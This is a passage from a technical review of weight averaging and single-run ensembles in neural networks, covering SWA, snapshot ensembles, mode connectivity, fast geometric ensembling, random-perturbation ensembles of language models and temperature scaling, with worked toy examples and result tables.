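Each network got better on the training data and worse on the test data, which looks like ordinary overfitting. The training loss had no bump on the straight line between the two sets of weights, so both were in the same basin. Calling this overfitting doesn't explain why the average is less overfitted.

### Flatness

The oldest explanation assumes that the test loss has roughly the same shape as the training loss but is shifted slightly to one side. Along a direction with curvature $h$, a shift of $\delta$ raises the test loss at the training minimum by $\frac{1}{2}h\delta^2$. For a shift of 0.1, the increase is 0.05 at a curvature of 10 but only 0.0005 at a curvature of 0.1. The same shift would therefore raise the test loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

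To compare flatness, Izmailov and colleagues started from the SWA and SGD solutions for ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 and moved the weights along ten random directions. The training loss and test error rose much more slowly around the SWA solution. Reducing noise in a quadratic bowl could not produce this difference, because such a bowl has the same curvature everywhere. The loss around these networks therefore cannot be quadratic over the distances they measured.

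Test error rose along all ten random directions from the SGD solution, but fell along the direction towards the SWA solution. Random directions easily miss such a path because, in a space of a million dimensions, a step of length 10 in a random direction typically moves the weights only about 0.01 along the line to any particular point.

Izmailov and colleagues therefore also measured the loss along the line between the SGD and SWA solutions, for ResNet-164 and for VGG-16. The point on this line with the lowest training loss was far from the point with the lowest test error. The SGD solution was near the edge of a wide flat region, close to where the training loss rises steeply, and the SWA solution was nearer the middle.

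In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected to the flatness explanation because rescaling the weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network computes. This happens along the toy network's valley $w_1w_2=1$.

The objection weakens the random-direction experiment, which used steps of the same length for both networks without adjusting for the size of their weights. In a network with batch normalisation, a step of fixed length changes the output less if the weights before a normalisation layer are larger. The experiment on the line is more robust, because multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 in both networks changes the length of the line between them but not the loss at any given fraction of the way along it.

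Another weakness of the shift argument is that it assumes the shift is equally large in flat and steep directions. In linear regression with $N$ examples and errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the squared shift along a direction of curvature $h$ averages $\sigma^2/(Nh)$. This raises the test loss by $\sigma^2/(2N)$ whatever the curvature, so flat directions have no advantage.

Huang and colleagues also cite a 2023 re-examination of SWA by Guo, Jin and Liu, who found that its benefit depends heavily on how well SGD has converged before averaging begins. Guo and colleagues conclude that SWA works mainly by reducing variance, not by finding flatter minima.

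### Valleys with one steep side

If the loss surface is a symmetric bowl and the test surface is shifted by $\delta$, with either direction equally likely, the expected test loss at position $w$ is $\frac{1}{2}h(w^2 + \delta^2)$. This is lowest at the training minimum, $w = 0$, so the shift gives no reason to move away from it. He et al. argue that real valleys are often steep on one side and gentle on the other, in which case the training minimum no longer has the lowest expected test loss.

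Consider the loss

$$L(w) = \begin{cases} w & \text{if } w \ge 0, \\ -5w & \text{if } w < 0, \end{cases}$$

and a learning rate of 0.1 with no noise. Starting from 0.45, the weight moves left by 0.1 at each step until it reaches $-0.05$. The steep slope there sends it back by 0.5, to 0.45, and the cycle repeats. Five of the six positions in each cycle are on the gentle side, and the average position is 0.2.

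Now suppose the test surface is the training surface moved 0.3 to the left or right, with equal chance.

| Position | Training loss | Test loss, shift right | Test loss, shift left | Mean test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average has a higher training loss than the minimum but a lower expected test loss, as in ResNet-164. A shift to the right puts a weight at the minimum well up the steep side, while a weight at the average can absorb some of the shift before reaching that side.

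A decayed learning rate would not have the same effect, because at a rate of 0.01 the average position in the example is only 0.02, close to the minimum. In the previous section, this kind of offset counted as an error because the aim was to find the training minimum.

Averaging helps only if the shift is large enough. With a shift of 0.05, it raises the expected test loss from 0.15 at the minimum to 0.2 at the average.

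He and colleagues prove general versions of both steps. They show that a solution on the gentle side has a lower expected test loss if the shift is random and equally likely to be positive or negative. They also show that, in one dimension, the average of SGD's iterates falls on the gentle side if the noise is bounded and the two slopes differ enough.

They also found such valleys in three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in all five runs of every combination. Along one direction from a ResNet-110 solution, at distances between 1.2 and 2.5, the training loss had a slope below 0.2 on one side and above 1.5 on the other. After adjusting for the different heights of the training and test loss curves, moving the test curve sideways by 0.4 along an asymmetric direction reduced the largest gap between them from 0.223 to 0.034. This supports the idea that the test loss is shifted relative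 to the training loss, but one training set provides only one shift along each direction, so the result can't show that positive and negative shifts are equally likely.

For SWA itself, He and colleagues checked ten further directions per network. Each direction was the sum of a random unit vector and the unit vector from the SGD solution to the SWA solution. The results were similar each time, with SWA on the gentle side. The ten checks aren't independent, because every direction shares the SGD-to-SWA component.

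How often asymmetry appears also depends on which directions researchers choose. He and colleagues found it readily in directions with only positive entries, but usually not in directions with entries of both signs. *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) links the side where the loss rises more slowly to directions whose signs match the trained weights. Moving in such a direction makes the weights larger, so part of the asymmetry may be the scale effect that Dinh and colleagues pointed out. The 2024 paper also reports that batch normalisation and its initial values affect the symmetry.

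### Bounds from stability

Another line of theory uses uniform stability to bound the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's expected loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Training is uniformly stable if changing any one training example would change the loss on any possible example by at most $\epsilon$, on average over the random choices in training. The expected gap is then also at most $\epsilon$.

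Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Analysis for Finite Weight Averaging*, derive bounds for averages of the last $k$ iterates. Their convex result assumes that gradients never exceed some length $G$, that curvature is limited, and that the learning rate $\eta$ is small enough for that curvature. Imagine two runs that make the same random choices on datasets of $N$ examples, only one of which differs. At each step, SGD draws the differing example with probability $1/N$, and this pushes the runs apart by at most $2\eta G$. The other steps never push them further apart. After $T$ steps, the expected distance is at most $2\eta GT/N$, which limits the gap to

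$$\frac{2\eta G^2 T}{N}.$$

For the average of the last $k$ iterates, the limit is

$$\frac{2\eta G^2}{N}\left(T - \frac{k}{2}\right).$$

Averaging the whole run halves the bound, as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also note in *SeWA*. Averaging the last quarter lowers it by 12.5%. But the second formula is also the bound for plain SGD stopped $k/2$ steps earlier, so the improvement comes entirely from including older iterates, which have had less time to diverge. *Revisiting SGD with Increasingly Weighted Averaging* (2020) finds a matching pattern for convex losses, where the bound rises as the average favours recent iterates more but stays below that of the last iterate.

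Without convexity, and with a constant learning rate of $c/T$, the bound for an average grows as

$$\frac{T^{\,ch/(ch+k)}}{N},$$

where $h$ is the largest curvature and $k = 1$ gives plain SGD. This looks like a large advantage for averaging. With $N = T = 50{,}000$ and $c$, $h$ and $G$ all equal to 1, the full formula in the proof gives about 0.024 for the last iterate and 0.00034 for the average of the last 20. But the learning rate in this example is only 0.00002, so the average lies within 0.0002 of the last iterate, and their losses on any example differ by at most 0.0002. Their true gaps must be nearly equal, even though the bounds differ seventyfold.

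At a more typical learning rate of 0.01, with a largest curvature of 10, both bounds exceed 1. Since the theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1, the bounds are far too loose to explain an accuracy gain of about one percentage point. With a decaying learning rate, the bound for an average can be higher than the bound for SGD.

In experiments with linear regression and with LeNet, a small image classifier, Wang, Shen and colleagues compared models trained on datasets that differed in one example. At a constant learning rate, averaging more iterates brought the two models closer together and narrowed the gap between training and test error. With a decaying rate, the LeNet average could have a larger gap than SGD. A small gap doesn't guarantee a low test error, since an untrained network also has almost no gap.

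### More symmetric predictions

Huang and colleagues studied what SWA does to networks trained with data augmentation, the practice of adding transformed copies of the training examples. A network should still label a rotated photograph of a cat "cat", but augmentation alone makes it only approximately consistent across rotations.

A model with two weights shows how averaging could help. Suppose one weight applies to the left half of an image and the other to the right half, and the model gives the same output for an image and its mirror image only if the weights are equal. If the training set includes the mirror image of every image, swapping the two weights leaves the loss unchanged. If the minimum has equal weights, noise makes their difference fluctuate around zero, and averaging each weight over training steps brings the difference closer to zero.

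Huang and colleagues extend this argument to large networks. They assume training ends near a minimum that respects the symmetry, and model the iterates as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process in a quadratic bowl. The weight space then splits into symmetric directions, which preserve the symmetry, and asymmetric directions, which break it. With augmented data, fluctuations in one set of directions don't affect the other.

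For a well-fitted classifier, they also take the noise covariance to be equal to the Hessian. A long average then reduces the loss by a larger factor in steeper directions. Let $R$ be the factor by which averaging reduces the total loss, and $R_\perp$ the factor for the part due to asymmetric directions. In a long average,

$$\frac{R_\perp}{R} \to \frac{\text{mean curvature of the asymmetric directions}}{\text{mean curvature of all directions}}.$$

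Averaging therefore improves symmetry more than overall loss if the asymmetric directions are steeper than average. For infinitely wide ReLU networks and a finite group of transformations, Huang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the ratio of the steepness in asymmetric directions to the average steepness. For rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, the bound can be as high as 4/3, depending on the network's structure.

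The first test of this used an artificial task in which an ordinary network was trained to imitate a perfectly symmetric one, so the exact minimum was known. With four rotations, the ratio rose above the predicted bound of 1.31 and stayed above it as averaging continued. The ratio was smaller for larger groups of rotations but remained above 1.

They then trained image classifiers on rotated images until convergence, continued for additional epochs, and averaged the weights from those epochs. In the table, consistency is the share of an image's four rotations that receive the most common prediction, averaged over images.

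| Data and network | Accuracy before and after SWA | Consistency before and after SWA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 87.83% → 89.83% | 92.97% → 95.62% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 65.89% → 74.93% | 87.91% → 96.05% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-S | 61.59% → 76.27% | 88.71% → 95.95% |
| ImageNet-100, ViG-Ti | 72.36% → 72.19% | 91.10% → 93.00% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 74.23% → 71.74% | 94.56% → 96.85% |

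Consistency improved in all twelve combinations of dataset and network. A finer measure, based on how far the predicted probabilities differ from their average over the four rotations, improved by a larger factor than the total loss in every combination. The ratio of the two factors ranged from 1.14 to 5.09.

Huang and colleagues suggest that much of SWA's accuracy gain comes from this added consistency, because accuracy and consistency tended to rise together on images. Their results on molecules are evidence against a general link. Across three datasets and three groups of rotations, consistency rose in all nine cases, by 0.68 to 2.66 percentage points, but accuracy fell in five. The changes in accuracy were small compared with their variation between runs, so the added consistency brought no clear gain in accuracy.

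### What the interventions tested

Rescaling the weights directly changes sharpness without changing test error. In the random-direction results, SWA networks were both flatter and more accurate, but this correlation doesn't show that the flatness caused the accuracy.

The restarts from SWA solutions are more direct evidence that the position within a basin matters. He and colleagues also made the opposite kind of change, training a ResNet-164 with batches of 128 and then with batches of 32. Training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, again without a bump in the loss between the two solutions. But both interventions changed the noise and the length of training as well as the weights' position, so neither isolates the effect of the steep side.

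Batch normalisation's adjustable scales and offsets have especially asymmetric loss curves. They make up 1.41% of the weights in ResNet-110, and averaging them alone improved test accuracy more than averaging the same number of randomly chosen other weights. Averaging all the weights improved it further. In an eight-layer ResNet, SWA also helped more with batch normalisation than without it. Asymmetry could explain both results, but a single batch-normalisation scale affects a whole channel of the network, so noise in it may simply do more damage than noise in an ordinary weight.

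Wang, Shen and colleagues replaced a training example, which directly tests stability but not whether stability causes the gain in test accuracy. Huang and colleagues compared predictions before and after averaging and found that averaging makes them more symmetric. To find out whether averaging does this better than ordinary noise reduction, they would need to compare it with lowering the learning rate on the same augmented data.

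## How can one training run supply an ensemble?

Prediction averaging, unlike weight averaging, can combine networks from different basins. What it needs is members that are accurate and make different mistakes.

Suppose three classifiers vote on whether each picture shows a cat or a dog, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right 89.6% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time, the same as a single classifier, if they all get the same pictures wrong. Independent mistakes don't help if the classifiers are usually wrong, though. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

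For averaged probabilities, Krogh and Vedelsby published an exact version of this trade-off in 1995. Let $p_i$ be the probability that network $i$ gives to some class, $\bar p$ the mean over $k$ networks, and $y$ either 1 or 0, depending on whether that class is correct. Then

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error is the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class, their average squared error is 0.13 and the variance is 0.04, so the ensemble's squared error is 0.09.

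The standard way to get varied members is a deep ensemble, which trains each network from different random weights, so five networks take five times as much training as one. Single-run ensembles try to get that variety from one run.

### Snapshot ensembles

Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, divide a run of $T$ steps into $M$ equal cycles. In each cycle, the learning rate follows a cosine from $\alpha_0$ down to almost zero:

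$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(t-1,\lceil T/M\rceil)}{\lceil T/M\rceil}\right)+1\right).$$

Huang, Li and colleagues use the schedule of repeated restarts from Loshchilov and Hutter, who wanted one better network from the end of the run. Huang, Li and colleagues also keep the network from the end of each earlier cycle for an ensemble.

For DenseNet-100, a 100-layer image classifier, they used 300 epochs and six cycles. With $\alpha_0 = 0.2$, the rate falls to 0.1 after 25 epochs and is close to zero after 50. At that point they save a checkpoint, called a snapshot, put the rate back to 0.2 and continue from the same weights. The low rate lets the network settle, and the jump back to a high rate pushes it away again. To classify an image, they average the class probabilities from the last $m$ snapshots:

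$$h_{\mathrm{ensemble}}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} h_{M-i}(x).$$

The ensemble uses the latest snapshots because they tend to have the lowest test error. The table compares the method with three alternatives on CIFAR-100, all trained for 300 epochs.

| Method | Learning rate | Weights at the start of each 50 epochs | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Two abrupt cuts | Carried over | 19.25% |
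| Snapshots without cycles | Two abrupt cuts | Carried over | 19.30% |
| Restarts from scratch | Six cosine cycles | New random weights | 18.38% |
| Snapshot ensemble | Six cosine cycles | Carried over | 17.41% |

The single network is the baseline for judging whether the ensemble is worth having for the same amount of training. Its error comes from the original DenseNet paper, not from a new run.

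Averaging the predictions of six arbitrary checkpoints from one run does not make a good ensemble, as tests of snapshots taken without cycles show. The step schedule in these tests first cuts the learning rate halfway through training, so the first three snapshots come from the high-rate phase and have much higher errors. The last three are accurate but make nearly the same predictions, so the ensemble never has several members that are both accurate and different.

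Restarting from new random weights after each cycle isolates the benefit of continuing from an already trained network. The restarted ensemble's members should be more varied, but 50 epochs is a short time to train a 100-layer network. On CIFAR-10, the restarted ensemble had an error of 4.52%, worse than the single network's 3.74%, while the snapshot ensemble reached 3.44%.

Carrying the weights over helps less in other settings. For the smaller ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, restarts from scratch cut the error from 28.02% to 24.54%, and the snapshot ensemble cut it to 24.19%. Even for DenseNet-100, starting each cycle at a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.2 gave the snapshot ensemble an error of 18.12%, only a quarter of a percentage point better than restarts. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that the higher rate helps because it moves the network further between snapshots.

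More cycles give more members but leave less time to train each one. On ImageNet, with 90 epochs in total, two cycles cut the error of a ResNet-50 from 24.01% to 23.33%, while three cycles cut it to 23.96%. A 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100 was less sensitive to the number of cycles, with errors between 21.89% and 22.16% for four to ten cycles.

A snapshot ensemble of that 40-layer network was about as accurate as an ensemble of two networks each trained for the full 300 epochs. That is a good result for one run, but well short of an ensemble of six independent networks. With a large enough training budget, an ensemble of networks restarted from scratch becomes more accurate than a snapshot ensemble, because every restarted network has time to converge.

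Huang, Li and colleagues measured test error along straight lines between the last snapshot and each earlier one to find out whether the snapshots lay in different basins. With a cyclic learning rate, most lines crossed a region of higher error. Averaging the weights of these snapshots could therefore give a poor network, even though averaging their predictions works well.

### Low-loss curves between separate networks

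In 2018, two groups independently found that paths of low loss can connect separately trained networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starts. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, test error on CIFAR-10 rose to 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. For two Wide ResNets, it rose to 66%. But they could join each pair by a path with a single bend, along which training loss and test error stayed nearly constant. This property is called mode connectivity, where a mode is a low-loss solution that training finds.

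They find the path by training the bend. The two finished networks, $\hat w_1$ and $\hat w_2$, stay fixed, and a third set of weights $\theta$ starts at the midpoint between them. The path runs straight from $\hat w_1$ to $\theta$ and then straight on to $\hat w_2$:

$$\phi_\theta(t) = \begin{cases} \hat w_1 + 2t\,(\theta - \hat w_1) & \text{for } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } \tfrac12, \\ \theta + (2t-1)\,(\hat w_2 - \theta) & \text{for } t \text{ from } \tfrac12 \text{ to } 1. \end{cases}$$

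Each step picks a random $t$, computes the loss gradient of the network at $\phi_\theta(t)$ on a batch, and uses it to move $\theta$. Over many steps, this minimises the average loss along the path,

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,1)}\,L(\phi_\theta(t)).$$

In the toy network with the valley $w_1w_2 = 1$, one bend in the path greatly reduces the loss along it. The loss on the straight line from $(2, 0.5)$ to $(0.5, 2)$ averages 0.084 and peaks at 0.158. Bending the line so that its midpoint moves from $(1.25, 1.25)$ to about $(0.94, 0.94)$ lowers the average to 0.0014 and the peak to 0.007.

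*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) uses a method from molecular physics. The researchers place a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between two trained networks. They move each one downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that none slides along it to an end point. Where the loss between two neighbours is too high, they insert another network. If a path still crosses high loss, they look for a detour through other trained networks. They report nearly flat training loss along the paths for ResNets and DenseNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a slight rise in test error.

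The evidence suggests that the networks on a path do not all compute the same function with rescaled weights, as those on the toy network's hyperbola do. Any two of Draxler and colleagues' ResNets or DenseNets shared at most 70% of their mistakes. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of a ResNet-164 at one end of a curve with those of a network further along. The error began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along the curve. From 40% of the way, the pair did as well as an ensemble of the two end points.

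Mode connectivity suggests that a network can move some distance through weight space, and change its predictions, without getting worse. It does not mean that separately trained networks lie in the same basin in the stricter sense that weight averaging requires.

### Fast geometric ensembling

Fast geometric ensembling (FGE) uses this idea without constructing any curves. If the useful differences begin a short way along a low-loss path, the long cycles of a snapshot ensemble may be unnecessary. Garipov and colleagues first train a network normally for about 80% of its usual time. They then run cycles of only two to four epochs, in which the learning rate falls in a straight line from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_2$ and climbs back in the same way:

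$$\alpha(i) = \alpha_2 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,\bigl|1 - 2t(i)\bigr|.$$

Here $t(i)$ is the fraction of the cycle completed at step $i$. The method saves a checkpoint in the middle of each cycle, when the learning rate is lowest, and averages the predictions of all the saved networks.

ResNet-164 was trained on CIFAR-100 for 125 epochs in the ordinary way, and the remaining 22 epochs were used to collect ensemble members while the learning rate moved between 0.05 and 0.0005. Successive members were about 7 units apart in weight space, compared with about 40 for successive snapshots of the same network under the longer cycles.

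The next table gives test errors on CIFAR-100, with training time measured in the same budgets as the SWA results. The three-budget results come from three separate runs of each method, with all the resulting networks combined in one ensemble.

| Network | Budgets | Independent training | Snapshot ensemble | FGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1 | 27.4% | 26.4% | 25.7% |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 24.45% | 24.69% | 23.54% |
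| ResNet-164 | 1 | 21.5% | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-164 | 3 | 18.59% | 18.91% | 18.21% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 1 | 19.2% | 17.9% | 17.7% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 3 | 17.01% | 16.97% | 16.88% |

FGE has the lowest error in every row. In the one-budget rows, though, independent training produces only one network, so those rows compare FGE's ensemble with a single network. With three budgets, independent training produces an ensemble of three, and FGE's lead shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.9 points.

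These comparisons allow each method the same amount of computation for training, but not for classifying images. One FGE run gives about six ResNet-164 networks, so three runs give about 18. Classifying an image with all of them takes about six times as much computation as with three independent networks.

On CIFAR-10, FGE again beat snapshot ensembles throughout. With three budgets, however, independent training had lower error than FGE, at 3.77% against 3.98% for ResNet-164 and 3.31% against 3.52% for Wide ResNet. Garipov and colleagues suggest that ensembles help more on CIFAR-100 because two networks are less likely to make the same prediction when there are 100 classes.

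### When a weight average matches the ensemble

FGE members are close together in weight space, so a single network with their average weights might predict much the same as the ensemble. This idea led to SWA. Izmailov and colleagues observed that FGE's networks lay around the edge of a good region, and they tried averaging the weights.

Let $f(w)$ be the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to some class on some input. Write each member's weights as $w_i = \bar w + \Delta_i$, where $\bar w$ is the average of the $n$ members' weights. For small displacements,

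$$f(w_i) = f(\bar w) + \nabla f(\bar w)\cdot\Delta_i + \tfrac12\,\Delta_i^\top \nabla^2 f(\bar w)\,\Delta_i + \dots$$

Now average over the members. The displacements from an average add up to zero, so the middle term disappears:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(w_i) - f(\bar w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i^\top\nabla^2 f(\bar w)\,\Delta_i + \dots$$

The left side is the gap between averaging predictions and averaging weights, and it shrinks with the square of the displacements. The difference between two members' predictions contains the first-order term, $\nabla f(\bar w)\cdot(\Delta_i - \Delta_j)$, so it shrinks only in proportion to the displacements.

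In the toy network, the checkpoints $(1.1, 1.1)$ and $(0.9, 0.9)$ have outputs that differ by 0.40, and the gap between the average of their outputs and the output of their averaged weights is 0.01. Halving the distance between the checkpoints, to $(1.05, 1.05)$ and $(0.95, 0.95)$, halves the difference in outputs to 0.20 but cuts the gap to a quarter, 0.0025. For $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$, the gap is 0.56 even though the two outputs are identical, so closeness in weight space matters as well as agreement on predictions.

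This result alone doesn't show that the weight average is as accurate as the ensemble. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the ensemble's advantage over its typical member is the variance of the predictions, which also shrinks with the square of the displacements. The gap between the weight average and the ensemble can therefore be large enough to cancel this advantage, or it can add to it, depending on how the predictions curve between the members.

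Izmailov and colleagues measured the gap for a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 after 20 epochs of FGE. The class probabilities of consecutive members differed by 0.126 on average, measured as the length of the difference between the two lists of probabilities. Those of the weight average and the ensemble differed by 0.079, which is smaller, as the theory predicts, but not negligible. The weight average and the ensemble chose the same class for 95.26% of test images, while consecutive members agreed on at most 87.33%.

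In accuracy, the two methods come out close. The table compares one-budget FGE ensembles with SWA networks trained for the same number of epochs.

| Network | CIFAR-100, FGE | CIFAR-100, SWA | CIFAR-10, FGE | CIFAR-10, SWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.26% | 73.91% | 93.52% | 93.59% |
| ResNet-164 | 79.84% | 79.77% | 95.45% | 95.56% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 82.27% | 81.46% | 96.36% | 96.45% |

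The FGE ensembles are ahead of SWA on CIFAR-100, though the lead is clear only for Wide ResNet. SWA is ahead by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10. SWA used a constant learning rate in these runs, so it did not average the same checkpoints that FGE combined.

On ImageNet, five epochs of FGE lowered the error of a pre-trained ResNet-50 from 23.87% to 23.31% by averaging the predictions of four networks. Five epochs of SWA lowered a ResNet-50's error from 23.85% to 23.17%, with only one network to run. When members are this close together, averaging their predictions adds little accuracy beyond what averaging their weights provides, and it takes more compute.

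### How varied are members from one run?

Garipov and colleagues measured how often two ResNet-164 networks predicted different classes on CIFAR-100. Two independently trained networks disagreed on 19.97% of test images, and two members of one FGE run disagreed on 14.57%. The FGE members were slightly less accurate (78.0% against 78.5%), and less accurate networks tend to disagree more because they make more mistakes. Dividing the disagreement rate by the error rate to adjust for this gives about 0.93 for independent networks and 0.66 for FGE members. By this measure, members of one run disagreed roughly 70% as much as networks from separate runs.

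*Deep Ensembles* (2019), by Fort and colleagues, compares these sources of variety more broadly. Networks trained from different random starts reach different modes and compute different functions. Checkpoints along one run, and networks sampled near them, can be far apart in weight space but still make similar predictions, so the distance between weights is a poor substitute for measuring disagreement directly.

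These findings help explain why deep ensembles remain the benchmark. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of methods for estimating how sure a network should be, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the gold standard and list snapshot ensembles among the approximations that need less computation. They judge that the best uncertainty estimates come from methods whose members reach several modes.

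An ensemble may get enough variety without separate random starts. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) extends the low-loss curves to volumes with many dimensions, which connect many independently trained networks. Finding such a volume from a trained network takes only a few more epochs, and ensembles drawn from these volumes were more accurate than deep ensembles.

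### Ensembles around a pre-trained network

Developers now often pre-train a network on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, specific task. A fully independent ensemble would require repeating the pre-training for each member, which usually takes more compute than fine-tuning.

*To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023) compares two kinds of ensemble with up to five members. The members of a local ensemble all start from one pre-trained checkpoint, while each member of a global ensemble starts from its own. Global ensembles were clearly better on every target task, with both kinds of pre-training. The members of a local ensemble all lay in one basin, with no significant drop in accuracy along the straight lines between their weights.

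Using larger learning rates or longer cycles to push the members further apart improved local ensembles as long as the members stayed within the pre-training basin. Once they left it, they lost some of the benefit of pre-training and the ensemble got worse. The large jumps that make snapshots varied when training starts from random weights can therefore be harmful when it starts from pre-trained ones.

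Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, skip the extra training altogether and add random noise to a pre-trained language model's weights. Their method, RandOpt, makes $N$ altered copies,

$$\theta_i = \theta + \sigma_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0, I),$$

and scores each on 200 examples of the target task. It keeps the best $K$ copies and takes a majority vote over their answers. With the usual settings of $N = 5{,}000$, $K = 50$ and $\sigma$ between 0.001 and 0.003, the search involves a million trial answers but no gradients, and all the copies can run in parallel.

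In the Countdown puzzle, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. RandOpt raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, on this puzzle from 64.8% to 85.0%. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, reached 68.5% with the same amount of training computation, though without a vote. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RandOpt raised accuracy from 10.8% to 63.6%.

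Gan and Isola's explanation is that large pre-trained models sit in a "thicket" of networks that specialise in different tasks. They tested 500 random copies of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. No copy of the half-billion-weight model matched the original's score, but 64% of the copies of the 32-billion-weight model did. Copies that did well on one task tended not to do well on others, and this specialisation also increased with model size.

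Some of the specialisation is superficial. Gan and Isola examined the answers of a RandOpt ensemble that was built from a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and scored 86.7% on GSM8K. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but presented in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems that it had got wrong.

RandOpt also requires 50 times as much computation for every answer. Gan and Isola reduced this by fine-tuning a single model on the ensemble's responses. In their main comparison on GSM8K, the resulting 3-billion-weight model scored 84.3%, against 87.1% for the ensemble and 79.8% for the original model.

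Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but disputed the explanation. They added random noise to the scores the model uses to choose its next token (a word or part of a word), without changing the weights. The noise was fixed for each member, so each favoured some tokens over others. Selection and voting stayed the same. They also tested a majority vote over 50 random samples from the unaltered model, without selection, and a single model made by averaging the weights of 50 altered copies. The table gives accuracies for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

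| Task | Original model | Weight average | Vote, altered weights | Vote, altered token scores | Vote, ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 68.4% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500, competition maths | 63.3% | 62.0% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 64.3% | 66.1% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

The vote with altered weights drew its members from 5,000 candidates, while the vote with altered token scores drew from only 1,000. When both methods had 5,000 candidates, their results were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method did better in three of the other six. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on finding special places in weight space.

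The two papers differ most in their results for ordinary sampling. Gan and Isola report 66.8% on Countdown for a majority vote over samples from this model, while Dufour and colleagues report 92.1%. Changing the weights seems essential given the lower figure, but with the higher one, voting accounts for the whole gain on that task.

Selection still matters for weaker models because their samples are too often wrong for a majority vote to work well. On Countdown, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights reached at most 34.3% with ordinary voting, compared with 37.4% with altered and selected weights.

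The weight-average column also shows a limit of the second-order argument. Averaging the weights largely cancels the random displacements. With 7 billion weights and $\sigma = 0.001$, each copy is about 84 units from the original, but an average of 50 random copies is only about 12 units away, so it behaves much like the original. The vote behaves differently because it combines finished answers, and a written answer is not a smooth function of the weights. A tiny change in the weights can flip one token, after which the rest of the answer may also differ.

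Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure around pre-trained weights. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola's measurements go up to 32 billion. They also found little sign of such structure in a 6.7-billion-weight vision model, where altering the weights and refitting the final classifier each time improved accuracy by at most one point on three datasets. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař tests whether good copies are easier to find by searching only a few directions in weight space. With the same number of trials on Countdown, the restricted search did better in two of four comparisons and worse in the other two.

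## Does averaging make a network's stated confidence more reliable?

A classifier that is right 80% of the time is more useful if its probabilities show which of its answers are doubtful, but trained networks tend to be overconfident. Weight averaging and snapshot ensembles could both reduce this overconfidence. So could a third method, which fits a probability distribution to the weights from late in training, draws networks from it and averages their predictions. A much simpler remedy also exists, and averaging is only worth the trouble if it works better.

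### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a score $z_c$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2017, divides every score by the same number $T$ first:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise the NLL on held-out examples.

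The cat-and-dog classifier in the first section was right 80% of the time when its confidence was 0.95, and 60% of the time when its confidence was 0.65. The best single temperature is about 2.1, which lowers the two confidences to 0.80 and 0.57 and reduces the ECE from 0.11 to 0.013. No single temperature can correct both confidences exactly, because 0.95 requires a temperature of 2.12 and 0.65 requires 1.53. Temperature scaling fixes a network's general overconfidence, but not errors that differ from one kind of input to another.

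### One network with averaged weights

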